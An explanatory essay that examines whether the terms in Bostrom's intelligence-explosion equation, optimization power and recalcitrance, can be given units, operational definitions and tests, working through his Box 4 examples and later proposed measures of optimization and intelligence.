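# Can optimization power and recalcitrance be measured or tested?

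## The equation and what Bostrom claimed for it

Optimization power and recalcitrance are the two quantities in a simple model of how fast machine intelligence might grow after it reaches the human level. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) used "optimization power" for the design effort that goes into making a system more intelligent and "recalcitrance" for the system's resistance to that effort. He wrote the speed of improvement as optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Critics object that nobody has said how to measure either quantity, so nobody can test the equation. Defenders reply that he meant it only as an aid to thought.

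The statistician Irving John Good had argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine far better than any person at intellectual work could design even better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

In Chapter 4 of *Superintelligence*, "The kinetics of an intelligence explosion", Bostrom tries to work out how quickly such an explosion would happen. He treats this separately from when human-level machines will arrive, since someone could expect them to take a century and still expect the explosion to take a week. He defines the "takeoff" as the transition from a human baseline to strong superintelligence, which is far above the combined intellect of present-day humanity. The baseline is what a representative adult can do with the information sources and technology of a developed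 country, fixed at the 2014 level (pp. 62–63). A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. The difference matters to him because a slow takeoff would give governments time to try one policy after another, whereas in a fast one everything would depend on preparations already made.

### Effort divided by resistance

The equation comes on page 65. Bostrom starts from a loose idea: the rate at which a system's intelligence increases depends on how much "quality-weighted design effort" people or machines apply to it, and on how responsive the system is to a given amount of that effort. More of either means faster improvement. He then calls the inverse of responsiveness recalcitrance and writes, in the notation he uses later in the chapter,

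dI/dt = O/R

where I is the system's intelligence, t is time, O is optimization power and R is recalcitrance. The left-hand side is the rate of change of intelligence. Doubling the effort at the same recalcitrance doubles the rate, and doubling the recalcitrance at the same effort halves it.

The equation is more specific than the idea that led to it. Many functions rise with both effort and responsiveness. For instance, the rate might grow with the square root of effort because researchers get in one another's way. Bostrom does not argue for simple division over the alternatives.

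Recalcitrance can change as a system improves, often rising because designers make the easiest improvements first. But some improvements make later ones easier. Bostrom's example on page 66 is a jigsaw puzzle, where the edges are quick to assemble, the middle is slow, and the last pieces are easy again because so few places remain. He thinks recalcitrance is high for human organizations, since a vast amount of effort raises humanity's total capacity by perhaps a couple of percent a year.

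For machines he looks at three things that designers could improve.

- **Algorithms.** These are the hardest to judge. On pages 69 and 70 he imagines a system with a set of specialised problem-solvers and a weaker general reasoner. Work on the general reasoner changes nothing in the system's overall performance until its answers begin to beat those of the specialised part, at which point performance starts to climb steeply although the effort has stayed the same. Anyone who had tracked only the overall performance would have thought the system highly recalcitrant right up to the jump.
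- **Content**, meaning what the system knows. A machine that read with the understanding of a ten-year-old, but at the speed of a computer, might get through the Library of Congress in a few weeks.
- **Hardware.** In the short term, twice the money buys roughly twice the computers, so a program that runs on a PC could grow by a factor of thousands for about a million dollars. A program that already fills a supercomputer would be far more expensive to scale.

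Bostrom uses the term "overhang" for a stock of unused hardware, content or algorithms that a capable enough system could exploit. Overhangs are a large part of his argument that recalcitrance might drop just as a machine reaches the human level.

Optimization power, for its part, is a sum:

O = O_system + O_project + O_world

The terms stand for the effort of the system itself, of the team building it, and of everybody else. The last covers only outside work that goes into improving the system. A completely isolated project therefore has an O_world of about zero, even though, as Bostrom notes on page 274, it began with computers, concepts and educated people produced by the world economy. Early on, the system contributes little, but if it shows promise, total effort still rises because the project hires more people and buys more computing power, and outsiders take an interest. Later the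 system may contribute more than the project and the world combined. Bostrom calls that point the crossover, and beyond it each gain in capability increases the effort going into further gains.

### The two illustrations in Box 4

On pages 75 to 77, in a panel headed Box 4, Bostrom puts assumptions into the equation and reports what comes out.

In the simpler case, recalcitrance stays constant at some value k. All the optimization power comes from the machine, which uses all its intelligence to make itself more intelligent, so O equals I. The equation becomes dI/dt = I/k, and its solution is exponential growth, with intelligence doubling at a fixed interval for as long as the assumptions hold. The interval depends on k, to which Bostrom assigns no value. On page 74 he allows that it might be seconds in some scenarios, but the equation is also consistent with centuries.

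In the other case, which includes dates, people outside the system supply a constant effort c before the crossover, and the system's capacity I doubles every 18 months. A constant effort can yield steady doublings only if recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/I, and Bostrom infers that fall from the growth he has assumed. He then assumes that recalcitrance keeps falling in the same way after the crossover, while the machine's own effort, again equal to I, adds to the outside effort. This gives dI/dt = (c + I)I. At the crossover, total effort is twice what it was at the start. The next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18, capacity grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months (an exact solution puts it nearer 17.97), and at 18 months it becomes infinite. Growth that would reach infinity at a finite date if its equation held throughout is called hyperbolic, and that date is called a singularity.

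The 18-month figure has some historical basis, but a looser one than the precise results suggest. Bostrom describes it as roughly in line with Moore's law, the long-run doubling of computing power per dollar, combined with advances in software. In an endnote on page 274, he concedes that hardware alone did not improve this fast from a constant effort, because the semiconductor industry kept adding people and factories. He judges an 18-month doubling per unit of input "more historically plausible" once software is included, but he gives no calculation there.

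Both cases in Box 4 leave out rising recalcitrance. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, gives an example in which recalcitrance and optimization power both rise linearly with intelligence. The rate of improvement then levels off at a constant, and no explosion follows. Benthall also wrongly says that Bostrom never mentions the possibility that recalcitrance rises with intelligence. Bostrom raises it on page 66, when discussing diminishing returns, and on page 73 he argues that a fast takeoff could happen even with moderately increasing recalcitrance if effort grew fast enough.

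### How far Bostrom meant it

Beneath the equation on page 65, Bostrom calls it "merely qualitative" until someone specifies how to quantify intelligence, design effort and recalcitrance. On page 76 he adds that the run to infinity would not really happen, because recalcitrance would stop behaving as assumed, at the latest when the system neared the physical limits of information processing. (He describes the assumption there as constant recalcitrance, which is a slip, because recalcitrance is falling in this case.) On page 77 he says both scenarios are "for illustration only" and many other trajectories are possible. Another endnote extends the caution to attempts by economists and others to model an intelligence explosion with growth theory, which he treats as a source of useful concepts but not of authoritative forecasts.

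Bostrom's argument depends most on the shape of the recalcitrance curve in the relevant region, which he writes is "not yet well characterized" (p. 77). He is unsure how hard it would be to improve the software of a human-level machine. The hardware might also be hard to expand if the first such machine already ran on costly supercomputers and Moore's law had ended by then.

His conclusions are much firmer than this. On page 65, where he makes the "merely qualitative" remark, he also says that a takeoff, if one occurs, "will likely be explosive". On page 66 he says that recalcitrance at the critical juncture "seems low". By page 77 a fast or medium takeoff "looks more likely", although he cannot exclude a slow one. His use of "explosive" therefore covers a takeoff of months or years as well as one of hours, so his forecast is less extreme than the word suggests.

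That forecast rests on the chapter's verbal argument rather than on the numbers in Box 4. The argument is that overhangs may lower recalcitrance near the human level, and that effort will probably rise as the machine shows promise and then starts to help. From the numbers, Bostrom claims only that feedback around the crossover tends strongly to make the takeoff faster than it would otherwise have been. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) reply to a critical review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, also treats the equations as a toy model for laying out qualitative possibilities.

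That argument mostly gives the direction of a change, but its conclusion depends on the size. Feedback that shortened a takeoff from sixty years to thirty would still leave it slow by the definition on page 63. To get from "faster" to "probably months or years", a reader needs at least a rough idea of how large the effort would be compared with the resistance. The question of measurement therefore applies to this conclusion as well as to the two worked examples, and calling the equation qualitative does not fully answer it.

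### Four different complaints

Critics who say that nobody can measure optimization power or recalcitrance may mean that the quantities have no unit, that they have no operational definition, that nobody can estimate them independently, or that no observation could count against the equation. People often confuse these complaints. Temperature, which is now easy to measure but gave physicists trouble well into the nineteenth century, helps to distinguish them.

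Benthall and other critics are right that Bostrom gives no units for intelligence, optimization power or recalcitrance. A forecast of 20 is uninformative without a unit, because 20 degrees Celsius is mild and 20 degrees Fahrenheit is below freezing. Even with a unit, some arithmetic may not be meaningful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out that an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. Such ratios are meaningful on the Kelvin scale, which starts from a true zero. Despite the missing units, Benthall finds Bostrom's model useful for spelling out intuitions about machines that modify themselves.

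An **operational definition** states a procedure that would yield a value. To measure the temperature of water, for example, one can put a mercury thermometer in it, wait, and read the height of the column. A tube with no marks would still show which of two baths is warmer, so a procedure can exist without a unit. Someone could also define a unit without having a procedure. They could declare the unit of optimization power to be one hour of work by an average AI researcher and still not know how many such hours to credit to an hour's work by an exceptional researcher or a program. The phrase "quality-weighted" requires that conversion, and Bostrom gives no rule for making it.

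An **independent estimate** of a quantity is one obtained without using the outcome that the quantity is supposed to explain. *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes on Hasok Chang's book of the same name, describes how early thermometer-makers struggled to get one. They marked their instruments at the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the space between evenly, but instruments with different liquids disagreed in the middle. Where mercury showed 50 degrees, alcohol showed 44 and water 26. To find out by experiment which liquid expanded evenly with temperature, they needed to know the true temperature, which they could measure only with the thermometers. Anyone who took mercury as the standard would find that mercury expanded perfectly evenly, whether or not it really did. The corresponding worry about recalcitrance arises from Bostrom's remark on page 66 that one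 could calculate it from the effort put in and the resulting improvement.

A **possible refutation** is a result that would show a claim to be wrong. According to the NYU notes, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found one for thermometers in the 1840s. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, one mercury thermometer read 360.5 and another, made with a different glass, read 354. Air thermometers filled at different densities passed, agreeing to within 0.3 of a degree. A critic who makes this complaint about dI/dt = O/R is asking what record of effort and progress would show the equation to be wrong, as the mismatched readings did for mercury thermometers.

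Regnault showed that the mercury instruments were unreliable without knowing the true temperature, so a claim can be refuted before anyone has an independent estimate of the quantity in it. A test of Bostrom's equation might not need units either. The equation implies that a system will improve faster if it receives more skilled effort while its recalcitrance stays the same, and people can sometimes judge "more" and "faster" without a scale. They would still need some way to tell that the recalcitrance had stayed the same.

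## Whether the quantities have units and definitions

Benthall finds three units missing, but the unit of recalcitrance is easy to supply, because the equation determines it once someone chooses units for intelligence and optimization power. Ohm's law determines the unit of electrical resistance in the same way, as volts per ampere. Suppose 20 researchers raise a program's score on a test by 5 points in 2 months. The program improves by 2.5 points a month, and dividing 20 researchers by that rate gives a recalcitrance of 8 researcher-months per point, which is the amount of work needed to raise the score by one more point.

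Researchers and test points are crude units. The 20 researchers may differ in ability, and a point near the top of the test may reflect a larger difference in intelligence than one near the bottom. We therefore need to check whether the results in Box 4 depend on units we don't have, and whether anyone can define effort and intelligence better than by counting researchers and test points.

### The units in Box 4

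For constant recalcitrance, Bostrom sets the machine's optimization power equal to its intelligence. Two quantities can be equal only if they have the same unit, so researchers and points cancel in "researcher-months per point", leaving months. The constant recalcitrance, k, is therefore a length of time. Intelligence doubles every 0.69k, so if k is 26 months, it doubles every 18 months.

In the case with dates, he also sets recalcitrance equal to 1/I. If recalcitrance is a time, intelligence must be a rate per month, which is a strange unit for it. For a constant outside effort c to double intelligence every 18 months, c must equal ln 2/18, or about 0.0385 per month. At the crossover the machine contributes as much as everyone else, so its intelligence is then also about 0.0385 per month.

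The mathematics is sound all the same. Bostrom has left out two conversion constants by giving them the value 1, much as physicists set the speed of light to 1 and measure distances in seconds. With the constants restored, his assumptions become

O_system = aI

R = b/I

Here a is the amount of design effort that a machine supplies per unit of intelligence. Benthall's version of the model includes such a constant. The other constant, b, is a quantity of work, measured for example in researcher-months. Doubling the machine's intelligence always takes 0.69b of work, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 takes as much work as going from 1 to 2.

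Bostrom prints his results without the working. The derivation below is an independent calculation from his assumptions. If C is the constant outside effort, the equation becomes

dI/dt = (C + aI)I/b

Let g = C/b, which is the growth rate that the outsiders' effort would produce alone, and let J = aI/b, which is the growth rate that the machine's effort would produce alone. Both are rates per month. Multiplying the equation through by a/b gives

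dJ/dt = J(g + J)

The strange unit now makes sense. What Bostrom calls intelligence in this case is the machine's own contribution to its proportional growth rate.

Before the crossover the machine contributes almost nothing, so the 18-month doubling fixes g at ln 2/18. At the crossover J equals g. The easiest way to solve the equation from there is to follow the machine's share of the total effort, s = J/(g + J). Its rate of change is

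ds/dt = g(dJ/dt)/(g + J)² = gJ/(g + J) = gs

so the share grows exponentially and doubles every 18 months. It starts at one half, and t months after the crossover

s = ½ × 2^(t/18)

Bostrom's three figures follow from this line. When the machine's intelligence has doubled, its share is 2/3, which it reaches after 18 × log₂(4/3), or 7.47, months. When its intelligence has grown a thousandfold, its share is 1,000/1,001, which it reaches after 17.97 months. At 18 months, exactly one of the old doubling times after the crossover, its share would be 1. The outsiders are still working as hard as before, so this would require infinite effort from the machine, which is why the singularity comes at that point.

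The constants a, b and C affect the three dates only through the ratio g, which Bostrom takes from past growth. Someone who measured effort in dollars instead of researchers, or who multiplied every intelligence score by 100, would get the same dates, so the missing units don't affect this result.

The length of the whole takeoff depends on where the crossover falls, because Bostrom's takeoff begins at the human baseline, whereas his 18 months begin at the crossover. The machine reaches the crossover when its intelligence equals C/a, and nobody can say how far above the baseline that is without a value for a. If the crossover came at ten times the baseline, the outsiders would need about 60 months to bring the machine that far, and the takeoff would last six and a half years instead of one and a half. In the comments on *Superintelligence 6: Intelligence explosion kinetics*, a 2014 post for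 an online reading group on the book, one participant asked how far Bostrom expected optimization power to grow and where he thought the crossover would be. The participant found the chapter too qualitative to distinguish AI from other technologies.

### The assumptions behind the dates

The dates depend on Bostrom's assumptions that a machine with twice the intelligence always supplies twice the effort, and that recalcitrance keeps falling in proportion to 1/I after the crossover. Changing either assumption changes the dates a great deal, even if growth before the crossover stays the same. The figures below come from the same kind of calculation and are in months after the crossover.

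| Assumption | Intelligence doubles | Intelligence grows a thousandfold | Intelligence becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box 4 as Bostrom wrote it | 7.5 | 17.97 | 18 |
| The machine's effort grows with the square root of its intelligence | 8.2 | 34.4 | 36 |
| Recalcitrance stops falling at the crossover | 10.5 | 161 | never |

The square root might be the right assumption if copies of a program tended to duplicate one another's work. A machine with four times the intelligence would then supply only twice the effort. In the last row, the thousandfold increase takes more than thirteen years, although the machine's first doubling comes only three months later than in Box 4. To decide between these rows, one would need to know how much useful design work a more intelligent machine does. That requires a definition of design work rather than better units.

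### Weighting effort by quality

Bostrom's phrase "quality-weighted design effort" gives a rough way to calculate optimization power, which is to multiply an amount of effort, such as an hour of work, by a weight for quality. People can count hours, but the weight is hard to measure. *What is optimization power, formally?*, an October 2014 post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Bostrom never defines the term, based on a check of every reference to it in the index of *Superintelligence*. That is slightly unfair, given his rough formula.

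Researchers' hours could be weighted by salary, so an hour from someone who earns three times the average would count as three hours. But salaries also reflect fashion and bargaining power. A program has no salary, and its running cost is a poor substitute because it falls when chips get cheaper, even if the program works just as well.

It seems more natural to judge quality by results, so that someone who achieves twice the improvement in the same time gets twice the weight. Suppose Ana raises one program's score by 10 points in a month while Ben raises another program's score by 5. Ana may be twice as good a designer as Ben, or Ben's program may be twice as hard to improve. If the weights come from these results alone, both explanations fit equally well, and anyone can redescribe a difference in recalcitrance as a difference in quality by changing the weights.

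An experimenter could separate the explanations by giving Ana and Ben identical copies of the same program. If Ana again improves hers twice as fast, and does so on other programs too, then an hour of her work can count as two of Ben's. Any remaining differences between programs would then come from the programs themselves. This procedure would define quality only if the ratio stayed about the same across programs. If Ana were twice as fast at designing chips and Ben twice as fast at designing algorithms, neither would have a single weight, so no single number for optimization power could describe their work.

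Bostrom seems to allow for several dimensions of effort on page 75, where he says that the machine's own effort must dominate at the crossover "across all significant dimensions of improvement". If effort has several dimensions, a machine could pass the crossover in programming but not in chip manufacture until years later.

Another difficulty is that the sum O_system + O_project + O_world implies that one kind of effort can substitute for another. In an endnote on page 263, Bostrom mentions Eurisko, a program that helped its creator, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, design a winning fleet for a war game. Lenat credited the win 60 percent to himself and 40 percent to Eurisko, but added that "neither party could have won alone". Under Bostrom's formula, removing Eurisko would leave 60 percent of the optimization power, even though Lenat said he could not have won without it. A product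 would describe their partnership better than a sum, but it would not determine which partner supplied most of the effort, so the crossover would need another definition.

Computing power can also appear on either side of the equation. On page 74 Bostrom lists buying more computing power as one way effort might increase, but on page 72 he treats additional computers as a direct improvement to the system. The same rack of machines could be part of O if engineers used it for experiments and part of I if they ran the program on it. This problem, at least, could easily be fixed with a rule for dividing the hardware budget.

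The 2014 post recommends looking for a definition in computational complexity theory, which studies how the number of steps in a computation grows with the size of the problem. A count of steps is useful as a measure of effort because it has a unit, applies to machines without reference to salaries, and doesn't depend on what the computation achieved. But a wasteful program takes more steps than an efficient one to do the same job, so by the raw count it would have supplied more effort. The count therefore still needs to be weighted by quality.

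### Bits of optimization

An exact definition of "optimization power" did exist before Bostrom's book, but for a different quantity. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed to measure how improbably good an outcome is. His formula is

optimization power in bits = log₂(1/p)

where p is the probability that an outcome at least as good would have come about without the optimizer. If a lock has 1,024 equally likely combinations and only one opens it, a person who opens it has achieved something with a probability of 1 in 1,024, which is 10 bits. Opening two such locks is worth 20 bits, because the probabilities multiply and the logarithms add. An outcome that is one in a million is worth 19.9 bits, as *How to measure optimisation power* works out.

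The formula requires a preference ordering, which ranks the outcomes from worst to best, and a baseline distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome without the optimizer. Both are obvious for the lock. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody will be able to calculate exact values for the vast majority of real problems. He compares the measure to ideal Bayesian reasoning, which updates the probability of every possible hypothesis on each piece of evidence. Nobody can do that either, but it still serves as a standard for judging practical methods.

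The baseline is hard to define even in principle. If the owner of the lock leaves it open one day in four, finding it open is worth only about 2 bits, however skilled the visitor was. Alex Altair (2012), in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*, could not work out how to specify what the world would be like "in the absence of" the optimizer, and wondered whether to imagine its matter gone. A commenter on a later post, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), notes that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. The measure should reflect that difference, but it can do so only if the baseline already includes it. The commenter concludes that finding the right baseline is basically the entire problem.

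Even with a good baseline, Yudkowsky's measure would be unsuitable for Bostrom's equation, because it measures what an optimizer achieves, while Bostrom's O stands for the effort designers put in. For example, a program with ten yes-or-no settings has 1,024 possible configurations. If one configuration is better than all the rest, finding it counts as 10 bits of optimization power in Yudkowsky's sense. An engineer who tries every configuration needs 1,024 test runs. An engineer who knows that each setting helps or hurts regardless of the others needs only 11, because she can test the original configuration and then change one setting at a time. Both engineers achieve 10 bits, but the first uses about ninety times as many runs.

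An early reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that his formula leaves out the number of trials. A reply in the same discussion distinguished the measure from "trying to measure how much effort something takes", because a problem that baffles one kind of mind may be trivial for another. Much later, a reader admitted confusing power with effort for years. That reader used "power" for a mind's visible effect on the world and "effort" for the resources its search uses, such as the number of rounds multiplied by the resources used in each.

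Yudkowsky's own wording makes it easy to confuse two senses of optimization power. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* he describes a mind's power as its ability to hit small targets in a large space of possibilities, which is what the bits measure. Later in the essay he uses the term for an input, describing the history of life as "optimization power in, and optimized products out" and saying that natural selection exerted roughly constant optimization power on the ancestors of humans. Bostrom also uses the term for an input, and he notes on page 274 that Yudkowsky had discussed an example similar to the one in Box 4.

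Combining the two meanings, with runs as the effort and bits as the result, gives recalcitrance a clear unit, runs per bit, but its value then depends on who is improving the program. For the same program with the same ten settings, it is 102.4 runs per bit for the engineer who tried everything and 1.1 for the engineer who changed one setting at a time. If recalcitrance is a property of the program, it cannot differ by a factor of 93 between engineers. The difference must then be attributed to the quality of their effort, which the bits do not measure separately.

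### Attempts to improve the measure

The number of bits also doesn't depend on how much better one outcome is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* illustrates this with a choice among three outcomes. Reaching the middle one should count for more if it is almost as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst, but the ranking is the same in both cases. The obvious remedy is a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for its value.

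That remedy has a drawback, because the zero and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius scale. Multiplying all the utilities by ten, or adding 100 to each, leaves the preferences they describe unchanged, so a measure of optimization that changed as a result would depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. According to the post, Altair ran into this difficulty when he tried to use the rate of change of utility. The post then considers measuring utility upwards from the worst possible outcome, which removes the dependence on zero and unit but makes the result depend on how bad that outcome is, even if it has no chance of happening.

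The post also examines a proposal by John Wentworth, who showed that maximising expected utility is equivalent to minimising the length of a certain description of the world. Description lengths are measured in bits, but this doesn't provide the missing unit, because each extra bit equals one extra unit of utility. Multiplying the utilities by ten therefore multiplies the bits by ten. The post ends its survey with "The search continues." *Defining optimization*, an undated research page, likewise reports that there is currently no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system.

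These failures damage Bostrom's case less than they seem to. The researchers were trying to measure achievement, and he could do without a utility-based measure of achievement if he had a good measure of design effort. Complete success would not have given him a measure of design effort, though it might have helped with the left-hand side of his equation, which represents the system's improvement.

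### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter also aimed at the left-hand side, with a formal definition of intelligence itself. Legg summarises the idea, in words that Bostrom quotes on page 265, as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent and the sum runs over all computable environments μ in which it might find itself. V(π, μ) is the reward that the agent can expect to collect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so simple environments count for more. One with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million.

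This definition needs no preference ordering from the agent, because each environment comes with its own rewards. It needs the weights instead of Yudkowsky's baseline, and nobody can compute them in general because no method finds the shortest program in every case. The weights also depend on which universal Turing machine, an idealised computer, runs the programs. Hibbard (2008) showed that the measure is biased unless one restricts the choice of machine. Otherwise, one could pick a machine on which the environments that suit a favoured agent have very short programs.

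Hibbard then adapted the measure to simpler, finite machines and proved a "no free lunch" result for it. Such results show, broadly, that no method does better than another on an even average over all possible problems. A score that separates good agents from bad ones therefore depends on deciding which problems matter. The result led Hibbard to propose a less abstract measure.

In Bostrom's equation, Υ could stand for I but hardly for O, because it depends on the reward an agent collects and not on the computing time spent collecting it. Υ does not suit Box 4 either, because the weights add up to no more than 1 and no reward exceeds 1, so an agent's score cannot exceed 1. An agent that scores 0.01 today can improve by a factor of 100 at most, which rules out a thousandfold increase in intelligence, let alone an infinite one. Anyone who wanted to use Υ in Box 4 would first have to convert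 it to another scale.

### Optimization per unit of resource

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon brought effort into the definition of intelligence. They proposed, in effect,

intelligence = optimization power / resources used

where "optimization power" has Yudkowsky's meaning. A person who opens two of the 1,024-combination locks in 4 hours achieves 20 bits at a rate of 5 bits an hour. The engineer who needed 11 runs would also come out as far more intelligent than the one who needed 1,024, which seems right.

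Besides a preference ordering and a baseline, this formula needs a way of adding up resources. Suppose two systems each achieve 20 bits, one with 10 hours of computing and 1 hour of human help, the other with 2 hours of computing and 5 hours of human help. Which is more intelligent depends on how many computer-hours a human hour is worth. Prices could serve as the conversion rate for practical purposes, but the ranking might then change whenever computing became cheaper.

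The definition still comes closer than the others to what Bostrom needs. Rearranged, it reads

optimization power = intelligence × resources used

and "quality-weighted design effort" has the same form, a quality multiplied by an amount. If the quality of a designer's work is the number of bits that she achieves per hour, then her quality-weighted effort is also a number of bits. On the problem that supplied the weight, her effort and her achievement are the same number, so Yudkowsky's meaning and Bostrom's coincide. For that problem the weighted effort would explain nothing, because it would only repeat the result.

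The weight given to a designer's effort could be informative if it were measured on a different problem from the one she is working on. One could time designers, human or machine, on fixed reference problems and record how many bits each achieves per hour. Suppose a designer averages 5 bits an hour and then spends 100 hours improving an AI system. Her weighted effort is 500 bits, however much the system improves. If the system's score rises by 10 points, its recalcitrance is 50 reference bits per point. Every term in this calculation has a unit and a measurement procedure.

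The weight set by the reference problems would also have to apply to work on the system. A designer who opens locks quickly may be no good at designing software, and a machine's abilities may be more uneven than a person's. Bostrom writes on page 274 that a self-improving machine's most important ability is its skill at the design work involved. The reference problems would therefore have to resemble AI research closely enough that a designer who did well on them would also do well at the research.

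## Whether the equation restates its conclusion

On page 66, Bostrom explains how to find a system's recalcitrance. If we know the design effort and the rate of improvement, he writes, "we could calculate the system's recalcitrance". In symbols,

R = O/(dI/dt)

Recalcitrance is then a residual, a quantity calculated from the others in an equation. Critics object that a residual cannot explain the figures used to calculate it. For example, if the only evidence of a program's high recalcitrance is its slow improvement, saying that high recalcitrance caused the slow improvement only restates that the program improved slowly.

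For example, ten researchers might work on a program for four years while its test score rises by 10 points in the first year, 5 in the second, 20 in the third and none in the fourth. Its recalcitrance would be 1, 2 and 0.5 researcher-years per point in the first three years, and infinite in the fourth. The equation fits this history and would fit almost any other. The exceptions are a program that gets worse while people work on it, which would have a negative recalcitrance, and one that improves with nobody working on it. Even a decline could easily be explained away by saying that the effort worked but decay outpaced it, since Bostrom notes on page 67 that organizations need constant reform just to avoid deteriorating.

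*Superintelligence 6* compares funding for renewable energy in OECD countries, which rose steeply after the 1979 oil crisis, with several indicators of technical progress. It finds surprisingly little relationship between them, and some of the progress curves are almost straight. It does not investigate further, and research money can take years to show results. Still, steady progress through a burst of funding looks like evidence against an equation in which more effort brings faster improvement. But anyone who treats recalcitrance as a residual can reply that renewable energy became harder to improve just as the money arrived, by exactly enough to cancel the effect of the extra funding.

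*What is optimization power, formally?* extends the objection to optimization power. It says that Bostrom comes closest to defining the term when he relates it to recalcitrance and the rate of change, and calls this "an empty definition". If the equation alone defined both quantities, a growth record would determine only their ratio. A program that improves by 5 points a month could have an optimization power of 20 and a recalcitrance of 4, or 1,000 and 200. But Bostrom's phrase "quality-weighted design effort" gives optimization power some meaning of its own, so the objection applies mainly to recalcitrance.

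An argument can include a definition without being circular, provided that its other premises support the conclusion. *Superintelligence 6* sets out Bostrom's chapter as a ten-step argument and marks the first step, the equation, "true by definition". One way to test the other steps is to replace O/R with the speed of improvement, which it equals. The fourth step, that O/R will stay high for a while before the crossover, becomes "the machine will keep improving fast for a while". The fifth, that a high O/R will produce explosive growth unless the crossover is close, becomes "fast improvement will turn explosive unless the crossover is close". The equation gives no reason to believe this. The post's author considers the fifth step the most controversial.

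Other steps are predictions that recalcitrance will fall or hold steady near the human level and that effort will rise. These are claims about the world, as long as someone can recognise low recalcitrance without first seeing fast improvement.

### The inference in Box 4

Bostrom also calculates recalcitrance as a residual in Box 4. He writes that an 18-month doubling achieved with constant effort "entails" recalcitrance that falls as 1/I. The algebra is right, because capacity that doubles at a fixed interval grows at a rate proportional to I, and constant effort divided by that rate is proportional to 1/I. But he derives the fall in recalcitrance from the assumed doubling, using no other facts about chips or software, so it cannot explain why capacity doubled.

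He then extends the same curve past the crossover to predict a doubling in 7.5 months. This step is not circular, because the prediction could turn out to be false, but the earlier doublings give little reason to prefer this prediction to quite different ones.

For example, recalcitrance might have been halving every 18 months because researchers understood the subject better each year, whatever the state of the machine. Before the crossover, nobody could distinguish this from recalcitrance that falls as the machine improves, because the two would have the same value on every date. They separate only when the machine starts to improve faster than the old trend. If recalcitrance follows the calendar, an independent calculation from Bostrom's other assumptions gives the machine's intelligence t months after the crossover, as a multiple of its value there, as

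2e^x − 1, where x = 2^(t/18) − 1

The first doubling now takes 8.8 months, not far from Bostrom's 7.5. But the thousandfold increase takes 51 months instead of 18, and intelligence never becomes infinite.

The inference also depends on effort having been constant. If effort was growing, the same 18-month doublings imply a different recalcitrance. For example, if effort also doubled every 18 months, it grew in proportion to I, so recalcitrance (effort divided by the rate of improvement) was constant. Bostrom concedes in an endnote (p. 274) that the inputs to Moore's law rose, so the assumption of constant effort matters in practice.

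### How much the curve decides

A simple family of curves shows what is at stake. Let the machine supply all the effort, so that O = I, and let recalcitrance be

R = kI^p

The exponent p says how recalcitrance changes as intelligence grows. At p = 0 it stays constant, at p = 1 it doubles whenever intelligence doubles, and at p = −1 it halves. The equation becomes

dI/dt = I^(1−p)/k

If intelligence starts at 1, the time to reach level I is k(I^p − 1)/p, or k ln I when p is zero. In the table below, k is 26 months, so every machine starts improving at the rate of the old 18-month doublings. The first column gives the past growth in effort that would have led someone to infer each curve from those doublings.

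| Past effort doubled every | Recalcitrance is proportional to | First doubling | Thousandfold increase | Intelligence becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never (constant effort) | 1/I (p = −1) | 13 months | 26 months | 26 months |
| 36 months | 1/√I (p = −½) | 15 months | 50 months | 52 months |
| 18 months | constant (p = 0) | 18 months | 15 years | never |
| 12 months | √I (p = ½) | 22 months | 133 years | never |
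| 9 months | I (p = 1) | 26 months | about 2,160 years | never |

The first row has the same recalcitrance curve as Box 4, but growth is slower because outsiders no longer contribute. Growth is hyperbolic in the first two rows, exponential in the third and linear in the last. The first doubling takes twice as long in the bottom row as in the top, but the thousandfold increase takes about two thousand years in the bottom row and two years in the top. Even someone who had watched the first doubling might struggle to tell whether it took 18 months or 22, and therefore whether the takeoff would last 15 years or 133.

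On page 76, Bostrom claims that growth after the crossover is explosive for "a fairly wide range of different shapes of the recalcitrance curve". In this family, the claim holds for any p below zero, and also for p = 0 if exponential growth counts as explosive. The range is wider if effort grows faster than intelligence. If O = I^q, the rate of improvement is proportional to I^(q−p), so when q is 2, growth is hyperbolic even at p = ½. Bostrom allows for this on pages 73 and 74, where he says that a fast takeoff could happen even if recalcitrance increases moderately.

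It also makes the residual harder to interpret, because growth depends only on the difference between q and p. A machine that improves exponentially might face constant recalcitrance while its effort grows in proportion to its intelligence. Or its recalcitrance might rise in proportion to its intelligence while its effort grows with the square of its intelligence. A record of its intelligence alone could not distinguish these cases.

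### Benthall's model

Benthall explores the lower end of the table. In his model, both effort and recalcitrance rise in a straight line with intelligence:

dI/dt = (α_o I + β_o)/(α_r I + β_r)

In the numerator, α_o I is the machine's own effort and β_o is everyone else's. In the denominator, recalcitrance starts at β_r and increases by α_r for each unit of intelligence. When intelligence (I) is large, the two β terms hardly matter and the rate of improvement approaches α_o/α_r. For example, if α_o = 2, β_o = 1, α_r = 1 and β_r = 4, the rate is 0.25 when intelligence is zero, 1.5 when it is 10 and 1.93 when it is 100, and the limit is 2.

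Benthall says the rate always approaches its limit from below. That is true in this example, but if outsiders supply an effort of 10 instead of 1, the rate starts at 2.5 and falls towards 2. The slip doesn't affect his main point that growth ends up linear.

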